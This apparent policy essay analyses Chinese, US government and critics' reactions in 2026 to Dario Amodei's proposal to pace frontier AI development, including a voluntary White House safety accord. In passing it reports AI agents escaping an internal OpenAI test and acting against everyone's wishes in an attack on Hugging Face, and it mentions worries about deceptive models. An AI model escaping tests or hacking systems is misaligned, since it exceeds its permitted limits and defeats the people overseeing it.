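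Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society Policy Institute, raised the difficulty with WYSO. If Washington wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The two governments could report incidents to each other, compare methods for testing models, or work together against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. Both would gain from this even as rivals, and Washington would not have to sell China any chips. But none of these steps involves a slowdown, which would require China to give up progress. Amodei's plan gives China little in return beyond a lower risk of disaster, which it would share with everyone else.

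An American could reply that refusing to cooperate would not spare China the chip controls, which already exist, and that a joint slowdown might still leave it safer than a race it is losing. This is a fair point about China's immediate interest, but it is less persuasive to a government that expects to escape the controls by making its own chips, because each year at full speed would bring it closer to catching up.

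### Where the editorial overreaches

ABC Color reports that the editorial accused Amodei of a "hidden agenda". But he had openly asked for all the measures it listed and said he wanted them to slow China down. The editorial's real claim is that safety is a pretext for the measures, and the wording of Amodei's essay can't show whether that is true.

They also claimed that Amodei wanted to exclude China from the global governance of AI. But he wrote that pacing the whole world "will require cooperation with China", as the Global Times' own reporters noted. A weaker version of the complaint holds up. His plan generally puts agreement among democracies before talks with authoritarian governments, so the safety standards would probably be written before China joined the talks.

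Xiang's charge of contradiction fails for a similar reason. A government can try to widen its lead over a rival while still wanting an agreement with it, and may even expect the lead to help in the negotiation. Xiang has instead identified an offer that is bad from China's point of view.

The editorial writers did not dispute the danger. They warned that shutting China out would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", using the central fear of Amodei's essay to argue against his remedy. They might have chosen the phrase for effect, but they could hardly have used it while maintaining that such risks are imaginary.

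### How Chinese analysts reach this reading

Chinese analysts had been describing American AI policy as containment long before September. In August, the news site Guancha introduced an interview with the scholar Cai Cuihong by tracing a single campaign back to the first Trump administration. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) starts when Washington put the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist. It then covers Joe Biden's "small yard, high fence" policy of strict controls on a narrow range of technologies, and ends with reports that the second Trump administration had considered banning Chinese models outright. Anyone who knows this history will probably see Amodei's list of measures as the next step in the same campaign.

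Official language has been consistent too. When Washington announced new worldwide controls on AI chips in January 2025, Guo was already saying that the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security" and abusing export controls to suppress China, according to Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025). So he could have made his complaint about fearmongering twenty months later even without Amodei's essay.

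In May 2025 the Trump administration moved to withdraw those controls, known as the AI diffusion rule, and agreed to very large chip sales in the Middle East. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which is affiliated with Chen's ministry, published an analysis of the change. Bishop (2025), in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"*, translates its title as "The U.S. Enters the 'Trump 2.0 Era' of AI Containment Against China". Chinese officials had seen the rule as suppression, and CICIR's researchers saw its withdrawal as containment. An interpretation that fits both events is hard to disprove, but the researchers had some reason for it. The chips were going to the Middle East and not to China, and at about the same time the US Commerce Department warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American law.

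By June 2026, US restrictions extended to the models themselves. Washington demanded that Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline everywhere because it had no practical way to check users' nationality. In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the demand to Cold War tactics. The Global Times used the same image for Amodei three months later.

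The second part of the reading concerns who benefits from a warning. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), wanted to explain why experts everywhere acknowledge the risks of AI and call for cooperation while the competition continues unchanged. She argued in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that defining the risk has itself become a field of international competition, in which states and companies promote the accounts that suit them. She suggested treating the contest between these accounts as a way to learn about an uncertain technology, and did not conclude that the warnings are false.

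*Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attributes Anthropic's May paper on AI leadership to fear of Chinese competitors. Xiao writes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that talk of safety has become "increasingly fused with national security considerations". CISS, in an article on the distillation dispute, asks how to prevent security narratives from becoming "tools of exclusion". Zhang Linghan, a Beijing law professor, complains in East View Press' *AI for good* that abuse of the concept of security has badly damaged trust between countries. Zhang's complaint is close to the concept of securitization, though Zhang means it as a criticism.

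Dong's argument applies to states as well as companies, including China. The first dangers on Chen's list are "public-opinion wars" and "cognitive warfare" by hostile forces, which threaten the Party's control of political debate. A minister of state security has as much to gain from treating AI as a security matter as the head of an American AI company does. Looking for the interest behind a warning is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true, and a reader who looks no further will distrust every warning equally.

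Some Chinese analysts also find the American belief in superintelligence strange. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University, who often talks with Chinese economic officials, compares it to the Daoist pursuit of immortality. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di says Americans expect general-purpose models to reach a sudden moment of enlightenment and fear that China will get there first. He prefers China's "AI plus" approach, which applies specialised systems across the economy. To someone with this outlook, a proposal that treats the next few years as decisive for civilisation looks either naive or like a cover for a commercial aim such as market share. Di still wants China to compete for AI users abroad by charging as little as possible, even at a loss.

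### A DeepSeek researcher's post

Distrust of Anthropic extends to people who build Chinese models. On 13 September, after the release of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a personal blog post that went viral. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run efficiently on its chips. He is sad that he expects AI to do this about as well as he does within six months to a year.

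He keeps working because other companies would go ahead without him. He wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged a model's training, their models would still end his career, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". The employees who signed the July letter had made nearly the same argument about competition.

The signatories turned to the American government for help, while Liu Shengyu wants the most capable AI supplied to everyone, openly and cheaply. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that. He thinks society could become either communist, with abundance for all, or like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, with a few companies controlling most of the resources and the best AI. He asked readers to guess which would follow if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever.

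This is one man's post, and its popularity doesn't show how many Chinese engineers agree with all of it. He also wrote with the censors in mind, and broke off his description of communism because of them. Still, the post is hard to dismiss as propaganda. He takes the power of AI as seriously as Amodei does, and he dislikes the race. He fears that one company will end up in control, and a plan to widen an American lead makes that fear worse.

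### Chinese warnings about frontier AI

Chinese officials and scientists have spent several years writing about the dangers of AI, which suggests that they don't see them as an American invention. Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises a November 2023 article by the Ministry of State Security on the national security problems that AI creates, including data theft, cyberattacks and military risks. The government released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that the government drafted the second version with research organisations and leading companies and released it in September 2025. A national standards committee published version 3.0 in 2026. Three versions in three years suggest steady official attention, although revising a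 framework does not necessarily change what companies do.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes the third version in its evidence. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a motive for finding encouraging signs, but many of its sources are public documents that anyone can check. A July edition cites the China AI Safety and Development Association, which researchers at the Carnegie Endowment describe as a safety institute built by some of China's leading AI thinkers. It also cites a Chinese expert who warned in June 2025 of "existential risks" once large models begin to deceive, a concern very close to Amodei's.

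In March 2026, Tsinghua researchers published *Non-State Actors' Misuse of AI and Its Impact on International Security* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a report on what terrorists and criminal gangs could do with frontier AI. They had earlier discussed the subject in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. The contributors include Sun Chenghao, who wrote about terrorists' use of highly capable language models, and Xiao Qian, who six months later told the Global Times that Amodei was protecting his company. She evidently believes, correctly, that one can take the risk seriously and still doubt his motives.

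Chen's essay is the most senior recent statement, and the danger he describes only partly overlaps with Amodei's. Both are alarmed by AI's growing ability to find and exploit software flaws. Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as new threats to China's cybersecurity, according to *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. But Amodei fears that AI agents will act against everyone's wishes, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, while Chen mostly fears what foreign governments and "hostile forces" will do with AI that works as intended. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concluded that China treats AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than a humanitarian question.

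People in China have at least two kinds of concerns about frontier AI. Some scientists and scholars worry about deceptive models and loss of control, much as their American colleagues do. The security services, which have far more power, worry first about political stability and foreign attack, and this gives China a reason to want strong AI of its own.

### The risk, the messenger and the terms

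The evidence counts against the simplest explanation, that Beijing rejects the risk. Guo himself said in February 2025 that China "takes the safety and security of AI seriously" (Global Times, *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences*, 2025). His statement could be mere politeness, but Chen's essay is too long and specific to be only that.

Hostility to Anthropic explains more. Two weeks before Amodei's essay, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV that officials often use to signal policy, published a post attacking the company. The post opens with Amodei's old promise that powerful AI could make the world "stunningly beautiful". Yet Chinese commentators can also admire Anthropic. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jang, 2026) recounts how, in early 2026, the company refused to let the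 US military use its model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Washington told agencies to phase out its products. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai called the refusal a "principled stance". A Chinese university can easily praise an American company for defying the Pentagon, so this example shows only that the hostility depends on what Anthropic is asking for.

The terms of a proposed slowdown best explain how it is received in China. In an article, Fudan University's centre for AI governance discussed a proposal for laboratories in several countries to pause together, subject to effective verification. The centre called the reasoning "pragmatic" and explained why a laboratory that stopped alone would achieve much less. This is one academic article and does not represent the government's position, but it shows that a Chinese institution can discuss a halt calmly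 when it would bind everyone equally.

Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the state-linked account set out two conditions Beijing wanted for substantive talks. Washington would have to prove that American AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, and all parties would have to jointly draw the line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". Amodei's proposals for evaluators and compulsory testing would partly meet the first condition. His chip controls conflict with the second, because in his plan the United States and its allies decide by themselves that Chinese progress is a threat. Beijing's conditions may be negotiable opening positions ahead of the September summit.

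Better terms might still not be enough. Chen says Chinese policy treats innovation as the primary driving force and security as the baseline requirement, and aims for a "systemic leap" in the country's AI capabilities. He also wants a comprehensive risk-prevention system in place soon, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), but he wants it so that AI can develop in an orderly way. Nothing in this programme calls for slower development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Dima quotes, takes Chen to be arguing that China must move faster to use AI to find vulnerabilities and defend itself. If Chan is right, more evidence of what frontier models can do might make Beijing speed up.

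## Washington's reading: a slowdown that would hand the lead to China

Republican leaders in Washington thought a slowdown would put China ahead. Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent all argued along these lines between 8 and 15 September 2026, although Bessent started before Amodei's essay appeared. Chinese commentators, by contrast, thought Amodei's plan would keep China in second place.

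### What they said in September

On 8 September Bessent said at an event held by Breitbart, a conservative news site, that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was aiming his remarks at Americans who don't want data centres near their homes. He also said "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI*. He had made much the same point in June, as Seth (2026) reports in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. So Bessent was already using the argument against other opponents when Amodei called for a slowdown.

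Trump first responded on Sunday 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, in Doonbeg, Ireland. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast. He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but did not say which, and later denied that he was playing down the risks.

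By Monday Trump had hardened his position. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. The same day he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the danger "a hoax" while the audience listened. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

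Johnson was milder. On CNN on 13 September he opposed an emergency moratorium "because China will overlap us", but he also wanted the heads of the AI companies summoned to the White House to "sort this out" with politicians (Womack, 2026, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*). He added that AI needs some guardrails so that it "doesn't run away". His main objection was to a moratorium, which Amodei's essay had not asked for.

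Bessent returned to the subject on 15 September, telling the House Financial Services Committee that the administration was seeking "the optimal growth rate" for AI, which would account for both innovation and security, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He added that "it does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". Nothing in his reported testimony suggests that he thought the optimal rate was slower than the present one.

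### The argument and its premises

None of the three men set out the whole argument, but their remarks fit together as follows:

1. The country with the best AI will have power over the others.
2. The American lead is small enough to lose.
3. China will keep going whatever the United States does.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the danger that a slowdown is meant to reduce.

If all four are true, American restraint amounts to surrender.

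Trump and Bessent assert the first premise without arguing for it, and they hardly needed to persuade Amodei, who shares it. Bauschard asks what exactly a country would lead in, and for how long. Those questions are as awkward for Trump as for Amodei.

The second premise is hard to reconcile with Trump's boast that the United States is leading "and will continue to do so", because a comfortable lead would leave room for a slowdown. There is fairly good evidence that the lead is narrow, since most estimates put it at a year or less. Bessent gave the committee a reason for more confidence, citing a "substantial lead" in advanced chips. He wanted to keep those chips from other countries, although the administration had itself approved some sales to China.

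Bessent stated the third premise, "China won't pause," without giving a reason. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave one on CNBC in September, saying that other countries are continuing to develop AI. That is true, and nothing in Chen Yixin's essay suggests that China intends to slow down. But this shows what China does while the United States is also going at full speed, and is weaker evidence of what China would do under an agreement that bound both countries. Trump showed little interest in finding out. On 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

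The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. In September the three men mostly took it for granted, and Clayton did not defend it until October.

The argument is also much stronger against a pause than against pacing. Amodei more or less accepts the first three premises, so he would slow down by no more than the American lead. To refute him, Washington would have to show that the lead is too small or uncertain to use for a slowdown, or that using it this way would gain nothing.

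### From Vance's speech to Sacks's accusation

Vice President JD Vance had set out the main elements of this view at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told the governments there that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He also said that when a large established company requests safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company.

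In July 2025 the US administration published its strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan*, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". The plan gives most of its instructions to government agencies and few to companies. It also recommends research into how to understand and control AI systems, so the administration regarded the problem as real, but the title shows that winning the race came first.

David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, was Trump's "AI czar", an informal title for the adviser who coordinates AI policy. In October 2025 he directed Vance's suspicion at one company, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture means rules that come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Sacks thought Anthropic's lobbying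 threatened American AI start-ups.

He had been more careful on a podcast that May, where he called superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about" but complained that people were hyping them to a level that no evidence supported. That charge of threat inflation could be true or false whatever Anthropic's motives were. But he also suspected "an agenda" behind the hype, and in October he said what he thought it was. By August 2026 he had linked this accusation to the race with China. He said that if a federal body tested models before release, they would wait in a queue like drivers at the Department of Motor Vehicles, and that "China's gonna win if we do this".

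Trump's version of the suspicion contradicts that of Sacks, who expects the rules to protect the companies asking for them. On social media, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump is right about the effect, the executives are asking for rules that would ruin their own companies, which is a reason to think they are sincere.

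### "Go ahead"

By September 2026 Sacks had left the czar's job and was co-chairing the president's council of science advisers. On 13 September he replied to Amodei and Altman, telling them to "go ahead". He wrote that he could not see what they saw in their labs, and that he supported a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were scary enough. But he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", and to stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic, since they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

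Journalists read this post in opposite ways. The Straits Times treated it as hostile, while KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) presents Sacks as backing the executives' warnings and the idea of a slowdown. Both readings have some basis, because Sacks supported a voluntary slowdown but distrusted the people proposing it.

Bessent took the same position in an interview with Axios in early October. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad, he called the warnings exaggerated and unhelpful, insisted that the United States could not let China overtake it, and said that executives who want a slowdown should slow down.

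This is hard to reconcile with the China argument. If a slowdown would give China the lead, it should not matter whether Congress or the companies decide on it. A defender could reply that a law would slow every American company, whereas if one company slows down voluntarily, its American rivals carry on and the country keeps its lead. The reply is sound, but anyone who makes it accepts the companies' main complaint, that none of them can slow down alone without falling behind. An agreement among competitors may raise antitrust problems, which is why Amodei asked for the government's help.

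The argument about liability is better. A company that expects to pay for the damage its models do has a reason to be careful, even without a new agency. But a court can act only after the harm, and it can't collect more than the company is worth. Liability may be enough for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it would not be enough for the disasters Amodei describes.

### Open models and the second race

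Critics outside the government made a similar charge. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that there are two ways to win at AI, reaching superintelligence first or publishing the open-weight model on which everyone else builds, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. He thinks China is already ahead in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads in six months for the Chinese model family Qwen. He reads Amodei's plan as requiring every model to have an owner who can withdraw it, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

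The download figure probably overstates Qwen's lead, because automated systems can fetch the same model many times. Part 2 of Amodei's plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which leaves room for smaller open American models. Still, Leavy has identified a real drawback. Bessent, who shares some of his concern, told the House committee that he wanted more open models, partly to keep the large laboratories from capturing regulation.

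But if China can gain influence with cheap models that are slightly behind the best, then Trump's slogan, "whoever wins AI, wins", is too simple, and gaining or losing a few months at the frontier matters less than Washington supposes.

### Congress and the ban bill

Congress had no single view. By 14 September, its members had introduced dozens of bills, some to regulate the AI industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

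The bill furthest from Trump's position is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Sanders defended the bill by saying that a driver speeding towards a cliff should "hit the brakes" rather than just accelerate less.

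Sanders's image counts against the fourth premise. If the race ends at a cliff, winning it has no value, and it hardly matters that China is still running. The image is less helpful against the third premise, because an American pause would not stop China, which could still take everyone over the edge. The pause would last as long as Washington needed to write the regulations. Given the figures for China's lag, that could easily use up the American lead, unless Chinese progress slowed too.

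Republicans were divided as well. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, leads Humans First, a conservative movement against new data centres. She asked for guardrails to protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race". She shared Trump's goal but wanted the rules that he called unnecessary.

### The accord of 29 September

Fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a document about it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Musk and Huang also signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several executives who attended without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who had indicated agreement with Amodei's call.

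The Accord is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into systems unintentionally. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems.

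The hacking clause is an obvious response to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and the outside auditor resembles the first step of Amodei's plan. But the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but no court can enforce it. The text leaves open the possibility that its measures could later become law.

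The Accord does not require any company to slow down. It sets no capability limit or waiting period, and gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a training run. It could cause some delay indirectly, if an auditor's bad report led a board to hold back a model. In the seven weeks after the signing, Google released four frontier models, the last on 18 November, according to figures in Freedom Bunker. Anthropic did postpone training its next model, but the Accord had not required it to.

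Trump's signature therefore marks a smaller change than it appears. He now accepts that the danger warrants a document with his signature, but his position on pacing did not change, and on the same day he rejected new federal regulation and endorsed self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Those terms are close to what Sacks had told the companies two weeks earlier, with an auditor added, and the meeting was much like the one Johnson had proposed.

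The timetable was set later, on 3 December, when officials met the six companies. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. The companies therefore have four months from the signing to set up checks on systems that some of their own leaders expect to become much more dangerous within a year.

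### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" as the name for the whole field, so he uses the term more broadly than Sanders and Casar do in their proposed ban. The force includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He has no background in technology (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*, 2026).

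The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do, so its report is due around February 2027. Its charter also requires it to review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and to strengthen the response "under existing authorities". That wording rules out asking Congress for new powers, at least for this part of its work.

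Trump thinks the government's existing powers are enough. On 14 September he wrote that his administration had already stopped AI companies from doing "bad, or potentially bad, things", and mocked Amodei for now behaving like a "perfect little angel". RedState's *Trump* (2026) links this to June, when Washington blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models. The block shows that the government can restrain an AI company quickly, but its purpose was to keep American models away from foreigners. A similar order would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which escaped from a test inside the company.

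Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Wall Street has such a body, FINRA, which supervises brokers and is overseen by Clayton's former agency. In August, Sacks attacked the idea of a "FINRA for AI", saying that Amodei and Hassabis were behind it and calling the "self" in its self-regulation "a total fig leaf". Within two months, a version of the idea was an option for the White House task force.

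### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill and that some senators want a special committee on AI. Any bill still needs Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. The states can act without him, although he has signed an order intended to curtail their AI laws. In Part 2, Amodei sides with the states on this.

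Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Part 2 had met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Freedom Bunker responded sarcastically to the speed limit on self-improving AI, saying that China would surely adopt one too. Casar answered that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thought the proposed waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically.

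OpenAI's leaders came closest to agreeing. Hours after Part 2 appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on AI capabilities, which developers would raise only as they showed that their safeguards worked. Parekh points out that they gave the government no role in enforcing the limits. Their plan fits Trump's preference for self-regulation, while Amodei's needs a law that Trump would have to sign.

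The administration's policy toward China changed slightly over the same months. In November, Bessent described a dialogue with Beijing on model testing and serious incidents, but the dialogue included no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

### Does the China argument answer the warning?

Clayton defended the fourth premise in October, when he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He argued that if America were not first, it would face greater risks from its adversaries and be less able to deal with them.

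This argument is persuasive for deliberate attacks. A country with the best model for finding software flaws can repair its own systems before a rival exploits them. Bessent also worried that Chinese models with 80 or 90 per cent of American capability could become available worldwide without safeguards. An American slowdown would reduce that danger only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on copying American models.

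Clayton's reasoning is much less persuasive about loss of control. If a developer can't reliably control its most capable system, whoever builds that system first also faces the problem first, with the least experience to draw on. A defender of Washington's view can still reply that somebody will build it anyway and American restraint would only change who does. This reply is serious, but it depends entirely on the third premise.

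A rough calculation shows what the China argument leaves out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent for whichever country wins the race at full speed, and that a slowdown would halve it for the United States. Suppose also that a safe Chinese victory is half as bad as a disaster, and that America always wins at full speed.

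Racing then has an expected loss of 10 per cent. Slowing down has an expected loss of 5 per cent if the United States keeps its lead. If it loses the lead, the expected loss is 55 per cent, which is the 10 per cent chance of disaster plus half of the remaining 90 per cent. On these numbers, the slowdown is worth it if it carries less than a 10 per cent chance of losing the lead. If the chance of disaster is only 1 per cent, that limit falls to 1 per cent, and almost any slowdown looks unwise.

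The numbers are invented, apart from Hubinger's guess, but they show that nobody can base a policy on "whoever wins AI, wins" without some estimate of the danger. Trump's estimate is that the robots will not take over. If he is right, a slowdown would be pointless even without competition from China. But he gave no evidence for this, and the argument about China provides none. Bessent's position is less clear. He called the warnings exaggerated, yet told Axios that his talks with the Chinese had covered AI agents that nobody controls.

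### Planning for the worst

Washington's best reply is that a slowdown can't yet be verified, because no government can see what happens inside a rival's data centres. A state that slows down in good faith could find out too late that its rival did not. That mistake might be irreversible, so a prudent government assumes the worst about its rival and keeps going. For the same reason, a planner given Amodei's range of six to twelve months for the lead will assume six or less, and will be reluctant to give up any of it.

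This is a strong argument against stopping alone, and a fairly strong one against Amodei's slowdown, whose permitted length depends on a number that nobody can measure well. It doesn't count against outside evaluators in American companies, who need not take up much time and whose work requires no trust in China. It also isn't a reason to neglect verification tools. If the problem is that nobody can check what China is doing, the government work on verification that the employees requested in July was meant to fix it.

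Planning for the worst also means planning for every bad outcome, including an American system that escapes its makers' control. A government that assumes the worst about Chinese cheating and the best about loss of control is being cautious about only one of those risks. Chinese planners can reason about the United States in the same way. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look to the other like preparations to dominate it. Trump's promise to keep winning gives Beijing as good a reason to speed up as "China won't pause" gives Bessent.

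## The critics' reading: a slowdown that protects the companies calling for it

Many critics think AI companies are calling for a slowdown because it would make them money. Officials in both capitals borrowed this explanation. David Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, and the Global Times quoted sceptical Western media in its attack on Amodei. One quotation, "an elaborate marketing pitch", came from The Atlantic, which was describing the sceptics' view rather than endorsing it.

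### Four complaints

The critics make several claims that need separate evidence. One is that the warnings are advertising. The Associated Press, which the Global Times also cited, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares while critics accused them of hyping AI. Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen robotics researcher, said technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more powerful, more mysterious and even more dangerous than it is.

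Critics also claim that safety rules would burden smaller companies. According to *The AI safety debate* in The Indian Express, some executives and investors fear that the warnings will give the largest companies a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that keep competitors out.

Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who co-hosts the podcast All-In, was more worried about open-weight models. He wrote that Amodei "makes the case to stop open source" and to concentrate power with Anthropic. His claim goes too far, since Anthropic denies wanting a ban and the rules in Part 2 would apply only at or near the frontier. But an open-weight model could reach the frontier, and its developer would then have to satisfy a regulator before publishing it, which could amount to a ban.

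Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, objects to private companies setting public policy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes Amodei's plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf wants more government control than Amodei proposed in September, including tougher enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, while Palihapitiya wants developers to stay free to publish their models. Both distrust Anthropic, but a law that satisfied one might well alarm the other.

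### Warnings before a share sale

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, six weeks after Amodei's first essay, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives a valuation of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price.

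Amodei and his six co-founders each planned to sell about $260 million of stock and keep more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The warnings continued after the sale, but this is weak evidence against the advertising theory because the founders still had a large interest in the share price when Part 2 appeared, eleven days after trading began.

The prospectus is more useful evidence, because Anthropic wrote it for potential investors. It has 93 pages of risks, compared with 38 in the prospectus for Musk's SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But companies have to disclose risks when they go public, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

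Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes at length about AI risk, read Anthropic's prospectus closely. He concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and wanted to sound like a normal company. He is very worried about AI, so he would find most prospectuses too calm. Still, if Anthropic thought fear of AI sold shares, it had little reason to play down the danger in its prospectus.

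Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising how careful it is, as Boston 25 News points out, so a warning about AI in general can make its own product look like the safe choice. This makes a common reply to the advertising theory, that no company would want to frighten its own customers, not very convincing in Anthropic's case. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier.

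The warnings carry a clearer political risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its positions on safety could bring "political backlash". It might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Lawyers list remote dangers in such filings too, but this one was less remote because Trump had already mocked Amodei in public. The Pentagon had also barred Anthropic as a supplier, though that dispute was about military uses of its models, not a slowdown.

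OpenAI fits the advertising theory less well. On the day Amodei's first essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given how much safety work there was to do (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A company using fear to sell shares would be unlikely to postpone the sale as that fear was spreading.

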